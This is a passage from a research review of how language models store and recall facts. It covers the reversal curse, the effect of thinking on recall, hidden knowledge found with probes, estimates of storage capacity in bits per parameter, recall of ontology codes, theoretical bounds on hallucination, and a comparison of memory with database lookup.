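Models also recall a fact less well when a question reverses the order in which their training text presented it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, each worded 30 ways. Some of the facts always put the description before the name, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. For these facts, GPT-3 produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name.

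When the training facts put the name before the description, the model scored 50.0% in that direction and 0% in reverse. Given one of these descriptions, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name, so the training had no detectable effect in the reverse direction. Using larger models or adding examples of facts in both orders didn't help. But a model can easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so the failure isn't one of logic.

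*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the reversal curse to next-word prediction. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but doesn't directly make A more probable after B.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When asked for the famous child of each parent it had correctly named, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though it needed only one right answer in ten attempts. They suspected that privacy training had made GPT-4 reluctant to answer, but Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry. More texts introduce Pfeiffer through her son than introduce Cruise through his mother. A similar imbalance could explain some of the marriages that GPT-4.1 recorded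 in only one direction in GPTKB.

The effect is much weaker in WikiProfile. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when asked the direct questions and 74% when asked the reverse ones. The invented facts appeared in only one order, whereas real facts often appear on the web in both. Rare facts are less likely to appear in both, which is why Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. If one mention in five puts the two names in the less common order, a fact with 20 mentions has a 99% chance of appearing in that order at least once, but a fact with two mentions has only a 36% chance. Golovneva and colleagues propose also training on a reversed copy of the text, with names kept intact.

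### Recognising a reversed answer

The asymmetry disappeared on WikiProfile's multiple-choice versions, where reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models have learned the connection in both directions and have trouble recalling it in only one.

A simpler explanation is that when the options for the Paterson question include Love and Money, the model can start from the band's name and recall its bassist, the order in which it learned the fact. Lin, Fu and colleagues found good evidence for this in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). They trained six chat models on the same kind of invented celebrities and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

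| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Who fits this description? | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | Who fits this description? | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The second row is surprising because the models could name the person unaided but did no better than chance when choosing the name from four options. When Lin and colleagues prompted them to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts they wrote began with a name. One model had learned that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, but it started from another option and wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed it. The models seem to have used each name as a cue for recalling a description, which works only if they learned the fact with the name first.

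In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) also found little sign that models store a fact once and use it in both directions. They studied models trained to fill in hidden words, which reduces the reversal curse. These models succeeded in the reverse direction only if training had required them to predict the first-mentioned name, and their internal activations suggested that they stored each direction separately. This kind of training is unusual, so the finding may not apply to models like GPT-5. Even so, a correct choice from a list is weak evidence that a model has stored the reverse fact.

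### Why thinking helps

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. For facts the models had encoded, thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and its recall of popular ones by 11. It also cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Across the models with built-in thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not directly recalled, compared with at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. It also made these models more likely to give the right answer nearly every time, which more varied guessing could not do. Gemma 3 has no built-in thinking, so Calderon and colleagues told it to reason step by step. This made it more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to be right consistently.

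A question such as who played bass in a band has no steps to work through, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help a model answer it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this by switching thinking on and off in the same models, and they propose two explanations.

One possible reason thinking helps a model recall facts is that the extra text gives it more computation before it answers, whatever the text contains. Researchers tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on questions made from Wikidata triples. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, however, filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

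The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Asked for the 10th king of Nepal with thinking switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from its thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. The model still got the answer right. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of the same length, it wrongly named the seventh king.

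Across both question sets, lists of related facts helped much more than filler of the same length, and Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to these facts. But they mainly measured whether at least one of up to 100 attempts was right. On single attempts, ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets, so filler alone produced roughly 80% of the improvement from thinking. Someone who uses a model as a database usually gets one attempt, so the extra computation may matter more to them than the related facts.

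Related facts can also mislead the model, because it has to recall them too and may get them wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of attempts ended in the right answer when all the facts in the thinking were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the Wikidata questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause errors in both the related facts and the answer, but the difference persisted between attempts at the same question.

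Keeping only the attempts with correct facts raised the scores to 31.3% and 59.8%. This filter would be hard to use in practice because the researchers checked the facts with a web search, and a system that can search could look up the answer instead.

### When more thinking adds errors

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 models thought before answering factual questions from memory. They acknowledge that some thinking can be better than none, but found that thinking longer rarely produced more right answers. For example, o4-mini wrote over eight times as much at its highest thinking setting as at its lowest, but its scores barely changed.

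In several models, longer thinking mainly produced more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it thought less. In one case, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details until it was "fairly sure" of the wrong year. A few models instead made fewer errors with longer thinking because they declined to answer more often.

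Zhao and colleagues explain the limit by arguing that a fact such as someone's birthday can't be worked out from anything else, so computation can't add information about it that the weights don't contain. This is compatible with WikiProfile's results, since thinking could still help the model recall a birthday it had stored. Once the stored facts have been recalled, the model can't answer most of the remaining questions, and more thinking only makes it more likely to guess.

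The evidence on long texts is less favourable. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses six tests of long factual answers to compare two models trained to think against similar models that were not. Both thinking models made more errors on all six. QwQ-32B's claims were correct 38.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. QwQ-32B wrote more detail, which might explain its lower accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 also did worse than DeepSeek-V3 while writing less.

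These pairs of models differ in training and in whether they think, so thinking itself may not be the cause. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) cites several other studies in which long thinking introduced unsupported claims or built on early mistakes. The drop in LLMpedia's precision when GPT-5-mini thought more is cleaner evidence, because the model stayed the same. Letting a model think about one date at a time may be safer for someone filling in a biographical dictionary than asking for the whole entry, although nobody seems to have compared the two.

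### Knowledge that never reaches the output

WikiProfile infers what a model has stored from its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked inside three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and calculating

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The result depends on the scoring method. One uses the probability that the model would write each answer. Another asks the model whether the answer is true and uses the probability of "True". A third uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. If the probe gives a higher K than any method based on the model's output, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

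Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") were each compared with four wrong ones, including "BMW", making eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer was higher for the right one in three pairs. Its probability of saying "True" when asked whether each answer was correct was higher for the right one in five. A probe of the model's internal activations scored the right answer higher in all eight.

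On about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based method. Hidden knowledge varied widely between models, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

The researchers also drew 1,000 answers to each question from the model. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one on 9% of all the questions, or about one in six of those the model had never answered correctly.

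This is a form of recognition, since someone had to supply the answer. The models' usual single answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy to 23.7%, and adding the right answer where it was missing raised it to 32.0%. Someone who doesn't already have the right answer can reach only 23.7%, and that takes 1,000 attempts and access to the model's activations. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may be ordinary stored knowledge that the right context would bring out. Larger models might also have less hidden knowledge, but *Inside-Out* didn't test larger models.

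### How far the result reaches

The model may have correctly guessed some of the facts that WikiProfile counts as encoded. The text it sees before the answer has a median length of 100 words and can narrow the possibilities a lot. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by rejecting facts whose answers the text gives away. For instance, they would not ask a model to name the country where an airline is based if the text already said it was based in Johannesburg.

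Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test on 14% of the facts but could recall only about 1% of all facts without the text. It may have stored the facts that it passed on but couldn't recall, or it may have guessed them from context, and a stronger model should be better at guessing. Running the same test on pages written after a model's training data ended would be a useful control, because any success there would have to come from guessing.

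The definitions also widen the gap between encoding and recall. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had a 90% chance of success on each task or question, independently of the others, it would appear to have encoded 99% of facts and to know only 66%. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the two percentages are close to those for the best models.

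GPT-5's results show how much the definition matters. Without thinking, it passed all four questions on 65% of the facts it had encoded, but it passed both direct questions on 83%. So about half of the encoded facts on which it failed at least one of the four questions were facts it could recall in the order Wikipedia gives them. The other half are better evidence of a recall problem, because GPT-5 could give the answer after reading the text but failed at least one wording of the same question without it.

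Calderon and colleagues checked several other possible weaknesses:

- They varied the pass mark, and even at 0.99 the best models had encoded nearly all the facts.
- They compared their automatic grader with one based on GPT-5, and the two agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.
- They repeated the main comparisons without limiting them to encoded facts, because the encoding tasks share their answers with the direct questions and might favour them. Reverse questions were still harder.
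- They compared the formal and natural wordings of each question in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference.

The last check compares overall success rates, so a model could still pass one wording and fail the other on many individual facts.

The choice of facts is a more serious limit for reference works. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have stored, so that even small models would have stored some of them. They took these facts from the openings of Wikipedia pages, which developers are likely to include in training data, and discarded any question that a model with web search couldn't settle. Even a little-viewed page that passed these filters is far more prominent than most entries in a large ontology. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply outside Wikipedia.

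In the ontology tests, models had to give codes without any surrounding text, so the results can't show whether a model had failed to store a code or failed to recall it. GPT-4o's near-zero score on codes that curators had never used could be a recall problem, but those codes appear in so few texts that many are probably missing from the weights. Ontology files also usually print an entry's code before its label, so giving the code from the label may require recalling the pair in reverse, which would lower scores even for codes that a model had stored.

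A version of WikiProfile for an ontology could test both possibilities by showing a model an excerpt of the original file that ends just before a code or label. Calderon and colleagues designed their procedure for use with other collections, and say a full test costs around $500 per model.

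## Training experiments and the theory of storage

Outside researchers can only estimate how many times GPT-4 or GPT-5 was trained on a fact. If they train their own model on invented facts, they know the exact number and can also calculate how much information the facts contain. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives another reason to use invented facts. None can be worked out from the others, so a model can answer only by recalling them. These experiments can show whether a model can store a whole reference work and how much training that would take.

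### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They chose all of these at random except the place of work, which depends on the employer. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996 and worked for Meta Platforms. They wrote each person a biography with one sentence per fact, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence.

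Researchers trained a small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on biographies of everyone in the dataset. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The model had therefore seen the question format in training, but its only information about the people in the test came from their biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
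|---|---|
| One, always the same | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording, facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and order | 96.6% |

The model in the first row was trained on each biography about 540 times and could continue the text almost perfectly, but it could hardly answer questions about it. Its best score was 33%, on birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, did no better.

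To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birthday, university and subject works for Meta, so it lacked those cues when a question gave only Anya Forger's name. With varied biographies, the classifier could predict the employer almost perfectly as soon as the person's name appeared.

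Recall also improved when the training text included questions about half of the people from the start. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Including varied biographies of some people also improved the answers about people who had only one.

These results offer one explanation for why models can't recall some facts they have stored. They also suggest a problem specific to reference works. Most mentions of an obscure ontology term may be copies of the same file, with the same fields in the same order, so a model could train on the entry many times and still fail to answer a question about it. Recall would probably be worst for facts far from the label, as it was in the biographies.

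### Two bits per parameter

In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store. The information in a fact, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely values it could have. Each invented person comes to about 47.6 bits:

| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
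| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Place of work | Follows from employer | 0 |

The birth date alone accounts for a third of the total, which is one reason dates are expensive to remember. The names add a little more. If the researchers pick N people from N₀ possible names and each person's facts have S₀ possible combinations, a model with P parameters that has learned everything stores

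R = [N · log₂(N₀/N) + N · log₂(S₀)] / P

bits per parameter. With 10 million people and 160 million possible names, each name adds 4 bits, so the total is about 516 million bits. A model with 258 million parameters that learned all of it would store 2 bits per parameter. For facts that a model has only partly learned, the full formula deducts the remaining uncertainty. A birth city to which the model gives a probability of one half, for example, counts for 6.64 bits instead of 7.64.

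Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. When the models saw each fact 1,000 times, the best stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. The shape of the model had little effect on capacity. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 after training barely reduced this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

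With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Adding unrelated text reduced it much further. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the training text described people from a population so large that each appeared less than once on average. After 100 exposures, the model had stored about one-twentieth as much about the people in the remaining eighth as it did without the extra text. The gap narrowed to a factor of 1.3 only after 1,000 exposures.

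Ordinary training is probably closer to this second experiment, since the web is full of facts that appear only once. However, filler that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm. Putting a special marker in front of the useful biographies also cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to starting every Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org", so that the model can learn which sources are rich in facts.

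They also estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The capacity estimate follows from the experiments, but the comparison depends on their belief that the roughly 20 billion words of such text contain an average of less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

### Other estimates of capacity

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a trained model gives a sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, someone with the model could write the sequence down in 100 bits, so the model must contain the other 604. They added this up over all the sequences and increased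 the number of sequences until the total stopped rising, which gave the model's capacity. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 may come from what each method counts. *Linger and Lose* (2026) measures the same models both ways. For ordinary 16-bit models, a method like that of Morris and colleagues gave results 1.5 to 2.1 times as high as a method based on six facts per person, apparently because it also counts other information about each person. The lower figure is more useful for a reference resource.

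Capacity estimates differ on other tasks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of the small set of extra weights that a common fine-tuning method adds to a model. It reports 2.0 bits per parameter for one model and describes this figure as a possible underestimate.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. The researchers looked for the smallest one-layer model that could learn every triple in a random set, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which appears to be a large improvement.

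However, these models also have a table that holds a row of numbers for every entity and grows with the dataset. In the largest test, with 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, the table held 99% of the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, the six largest datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, with signs of levelling off. This agrees well with the estimate of two bits.

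Tests on real models also suggest that larger models store more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones, even though reasoning per parameter has improved quickly. A limit on storage would produce these results, but larger models may also learn more from a few mentions of a fact, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

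### Room for the Gene Ontology and Wikidata

A seven-digit code has ten million possible values, so it contains at most log₂(10,000,000) ≈ 23.25 bits. The 42,854 Gene Ontology codes in the test by Bombieri and colleagues therefore contain at most

42,854 × 23.25 ≈ 996,000 bits.

At two bits per parameter, they would fit into half a million parameters, or 0.007% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Even at about 0.05 bits per parameter, the rate from the experiment with unrelated text, they would need only 20 million parameters.

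About 400,000 of those bits specify which codes exist, and the other 600,000 specify which label each code belongs to. GPT-4 tended to give real codes for the wrong labels, which suggests that it had more of the first kind of information than the second.

The estimate leaves out the labels, definitions and links. If these took another 1,000 bits per concept, the whole ontology would need about 22 million parameters, only 0.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model. So a lack of space can't explain why GPT-4 got only 13% of the codes right. Mentioning every code a thousand times, at 30 tokens per mention, would take only 1.3 billion tokens, a tiny part of a modern training collection. Developers could therefore teach a model the Gene Ontology, but ordinary web text mentions most of the codes far too rarely.

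Picking one of Wikidata's 113 million entities takes about 27 bits. If each of its 1.62 billion assertions took that much, the total would be roughly 43 billion bits, or 22 billion parameters at two bits per parameter. This estimate is crude because many assertions have predictable objects and would need less, while long identifiers would need more, and it leaves out the entities' names. A model with a trillion parameters should have enough room, but one with 7 billion would not.

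The training would take a lot of computation, however. At 20 tokens per mention, 100 mentions of every assertion would take over 3 trillion tokens, and 1,000 mentions would take 32 trillion. The model would also need room for everything else people expect it to learn.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* that learning all of Wikidata in 100 passes would take 1,000 billion parameters, far more than the estimate of 22 billion above. They counted 15 billion triples, about nine times the number of assertions used above, perhaps because they included labels, references and other technical records. At the same rate, 1.62 billion assertions would need about 108 billion parameters. This is still five times the earlier estimate, partly because 100 passes are too few for a model to reach its full storage capacity.

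### How many repetitions a fact needs

Lu and colleagues got their rate from experiments on real facts, mainly from a table of 10 million companies with fields such as founding date and registration number. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn while reproducing 95% of them exactly. Capacity grew in proportion to model size. It also grew with the number of passes over the data, quickly at first, and levelled off at around 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, capacity was almost zero.

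A model may not need 35 mentions to learn a fact. The models in the study had at most 500 million parameters, most started with no knowledge of language, and a model with zero capacity at the 95% mark could still have learned some of the facts. But large models usually make only one pass through most of their training text, so how often a fact occurs in that text matters a great deal. Lu and colleagues also found that facts learned later overwrote earlier ones, which would hurt rare facts most because they are seldom repeated.

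Lu and colleagues' models needed about as much capacity to learn both who runs a company and which company that person runs as to learn two unrelated facts. With a thesaurus, such a model would in effect store every link between a broader and a narrower term twice. By contrast, Basareh and colleagues' models needed less width for relations that hold in both directions than for random facts. This saving disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so Lu and colleagues' training method may explain the inefficiency they saw.

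The largest direct attempt to put a knowledge base into a model is a 2024 study by He and colleagues, who further trained four existing models on 46 million Wikidata triples. Given a subject and a relation, such as the Palaeontological Museum in Munich and "architect", the model had to produce the object. In each round, the researchers trained on 30% of the triples, favouring those the model did worst on. In a trial on 1% of the data, this method brought a small model to 95% accuracy in about 32,000 steps instead of 50,000.

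On a random sample of the full set, LLaMA-2-13B scored 81.6% and the much smaller T5-large scored 63.1%. Answers that share words with the right one get partial credit, so the percentage of exact answers is lower. All four models did worse on rare entities and relations than on common ones. Increasing LLaMA-2 from 7 to 13 billion parameters made little difference to either.

Lack of capacity is again an unlikely explanation for LLaMA-2-13B's errors. The triples involve 10.5 million entities, so each object takes at most about 23 bits, and all the objects together take about 1.1 billion bits. Storing them at two bits per parameter would take roughly 540 million parameters, or 4% of the model. The same weights also had to hold what the model had already learned, but more passes over the data would probably have helped more than extra capacity.

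After brief fine-tuning, the models trained on Wikidata also answered ordinary questions from PopQA better than the same models without that training. They were less successful at filling in missing facts, and had more trouble reversing a stored fact than combining two.

### Teaching a model the codes

Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, tested what happens when researchers fine-tune a model on identifiers. They compared Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell, terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), and proteins with their gene symbols. Before any fine-tuning, the models scored as follows:

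| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol for a protein | 73.7% | 88.9% | 95.3% |
| Code for a Gene Ontology term | 2.4% | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| Code for an HPO term | 0.4% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| Protein for a gene symbol | 22.8% | 51.6% | 59.7% |
| Term for a Gene Ontology code | 0.5% | 7.2% | 18.4% |
| Term for an HPO code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o scored 95% on gene symbols but 9% on HPO codes for two reasons. A model can partly work out a symbol such as TP53 from the name, tumor protein p53, so there is less to remember. Symbols also appear in far more papers. In samples of 200, the average gene symbol appeared in about 1,860 PubMed Central papers, the average Gene Ontology code in 17 and the average HPO code in one. The comparison can't show how much each reason contributes to the gap.

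All three models were more accurate at giving the identifier for a term than at naming the term for an identifier. This counts against the idea that models do badly on codes because ontology files print the code first. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that articles usually put the code after the term, so models mostly learn the pair in that order. For genes, part of the difference may also arise because a long name is harder to match exactly than a short symbol.

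They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 pairs from each resource. Each pair appeared in five differently worded prompts over 20 passes, so the model was trained on it 100 times. The table compares its scores on those pairs with its scores on all the others.

| Question | Trained pairs, before | Trained pairs, after | Other pairs, before | Other pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
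| Code for a Gene Ontology term | 2.5% | 79.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Code for an HPO term | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Gene symbol for a protein | 71.0% | 93.5% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Protein for a gene symbol | 26.0% | 70.5% | 22.7% | 30.6% |

Learning 200 arbitrary codes didn't help the model with the rest, because the codes follow no rule that it could learn. Practice with gene symbols did carry over to new ones. Pericharla and colleagues report, as their headline figure, that the model corrected its answers for 13.9% of the unseen proteins, but it also got 6.0% wrong that it had previously got right, so the net gain was about 8 points.

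The failure on HPO codes is surprising, since the model was trained on them as often as on the Gene Ontology codes and both have seven digits. Pericharla and colleagues argue that fine-tuning works best on facts a model has already partly learned, and that HPO codes are too rare for that. This may be right, but the codes can be learned. Two hundred of them contain under 5,000 bits, and the method adds about 168 million trainable weights to a model of this size. The researchers tried only one set of training settings, and they cite work in which up to 100 passes improved results on difficult HPO terms. Fine-tuning also worked for ICD-10 codes in the medical coding study described earlier.

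Their test also supports the earlier explanation that GPT-4o scored low on the Gene Ontology because its test list included less common codes. When GPT-4o was tested on 1,839 terms, the same number as GPT-4, it did slightly better than GPT-4.

### Facts that appear once

Some errors would remain even if a model had unlimited storage and perfect training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements cannot be much lower than the share of training statements whose fact appears only once.

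The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical result that uses the number of facts seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Suppose someone has read a million documents, each stating one fact, and 200,000 of those facts appeared in only one document. The chance that the next document will state a fact the reader hasn't seen is then about 200,000 in a million, or 20%.

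Training pushes a model to imitate the text as a whole, so about 20% of the statements it generates should also be new. The model has no way to determine which new statements are true. For example, it might write that someone had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, but for each true statement of this kind there are vast numbers of equally plausible false ones. Nearly all of the new statements will therefore be false.

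Kalai and Vempala express this as a bound that holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

H ≥ M − C − 300 · F/E − 7/√n

Here H is the share of the model's statements that are false, M is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, F/E is the ratio of true facts to possible false ones, n is the number of documents, and C is the model's miscalibration. A model is perfectly calibrated in the paper's sense if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that probability in real text.

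In the example, M is 0.2 and n is a million. If false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one, a perfectly calibrated model has

H ≥ 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007 ≈ 0.193,

so at least 19% of its statements are false. If C were 0.15, the bound would fall to about 4%.

The proof depends on several simplifications:

- The training documents are independent samples, contain no errors and state at most one fact each.
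- The facts are arbitrary, so nothing in the training text shows whether an unseen statement is true.
- No unseen statement is much more likely than the others to be true or to appear in text.
- The model writes without a prompt, whereas someone who uses it as a database asks about a particular entry.

The third condition matters for the formula as well as for the proof. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the part of this condition about how likely statements are to appear, the error term grows with the number of documents, so the bound is vacuous for a large enough training set.

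The first condition favours the model, since real training text contains errors. Kalai and Vempala present the bound as a minimum under favourable conditions, and it does not account for most of the errors seen in the other experiments. The theory gives no statistical reason for a model to get a fact wrong if the fact appears several times in training, yet the models trained by Lu and colleagues needed dozens of passes to learn facts. Kalai and Vempala accept that limited capacity and other causes can add errors.

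They give references to academic papers as a case where the bound should be low, since authors and indexes list every paper in several places. That may be too optimistic, since little-cited papers hardly appear in the training text that Zhong and colleagues searched. Arbitrary codes probably also appear once or never. Few texts print them, and before training, developers try to remove duplicate documents, which would include extra copies of an ontology.

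A model can avoid false answers despite the bound if it gives up calibration. One that only repeated statements from its training text would never say anything false in this idealized setting, but its miscalibration would be about 20%, which brings the bound down to zero. Declining to answer similarly avoids false answers by giving up calibration. Writers seldom break off to admit ignorance, so a model trained only to imitate text will seldom do so either, and developers have to add the behaviour in later training. Kalai and Vempala note that such training made GPT-4 less calibrated on a multiple-choice exam.

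*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, extended the argument to models that receive a question and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, they expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone. They think these errors persist partly because tests reward guessing. AA-Omniscience instead adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore loses 0.8 points on average, and a model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

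## Memory compared with lookup

When a model is unsure of a fact, it may be able to look it up instead of guessing or abstaining. Most current assistants can search the web, and developers can connect a model to a database. Lookup takes extra time and can fail in its own ways, so its value depends on how much accuracy it adds and whether the model can identify when it is needed.

### The case for each

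Recalling facts from memory requires only the model, and it is fast. In one test below, a model took 2.1 seconds to answer from memory and 5.5 seconds with a database tool. A model can also handle loose wording. If a doctor writes "diminished reflexes" and the ontology only has "decreased reflexes", a plain database query finds nothing, but a model can match the two. Models also hold facts about things that no database lists. More than half of the entities in GPTKB v1.5 are not in Wikidata, though only about three-quarters of its statements are true.

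A database can return every entry that meets a condition, so it can also count them. It gives exact codes and can store the source and date of each fact, whereas a model can't reliably report which text it learned a fact from. If a fact in a database is wrong, an editor changes one row and every later query gets the new value, while correcting a model takes further training. A database can also return nothing, which shows the user that the entry is missing. When the user has the exact term, a database is faster because the query doesn't need a model.

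### Why small error rates matter

Suppose a biographical dictionary has ten fields per entry, and a model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent, the whole entry is right with probability p¹⁰. At 75% per field, the accuracy of GPTKB v1.5, that is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06,

so only about 6% of entries would be entirely right. At 94.5%, the best figure for GPTKB 2.0, it would be about 57%. To get 95% of entries entirely right, the model would need about 99.5% accuracy per field.

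As with the generated biographies, errors probably cluster. In the extreme case, a model with 75% accuracy per field could get a quarter of the entries completely wrong and the rest completely right. The number of wrong fields would be the same as if the errors were spread evenly, and nothing in the text would mark the bad entries.

### Lookup on PopQA

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, the 2022 study that introduced PopQA, also tested lookup. A search program called a retriever found one Wikipedia passage for each question, and the researchers put it in the prompt. GPT-3's score rose by about 7 points with the retriever that did best overall. The table shows how its answers changed.

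| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Lookup corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and changed 10% from right to wrong. Whether it helped depended mostly on whether the retriever found a passage containing the answer, which it did for only 42% of the questions. The study's figures imply that the passage raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51% to 84% on those questions and lowered it from 22% to 10% on the rest. When the passage didn't contain the right answer, GPT-3 often took a wrong one from it.

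Lookup helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retriever beat the much larger GPT-3 without a retriever. On the most popular subjects, GPT-3's memory was as good as lookup or better.

### Candidate codes from an ontology

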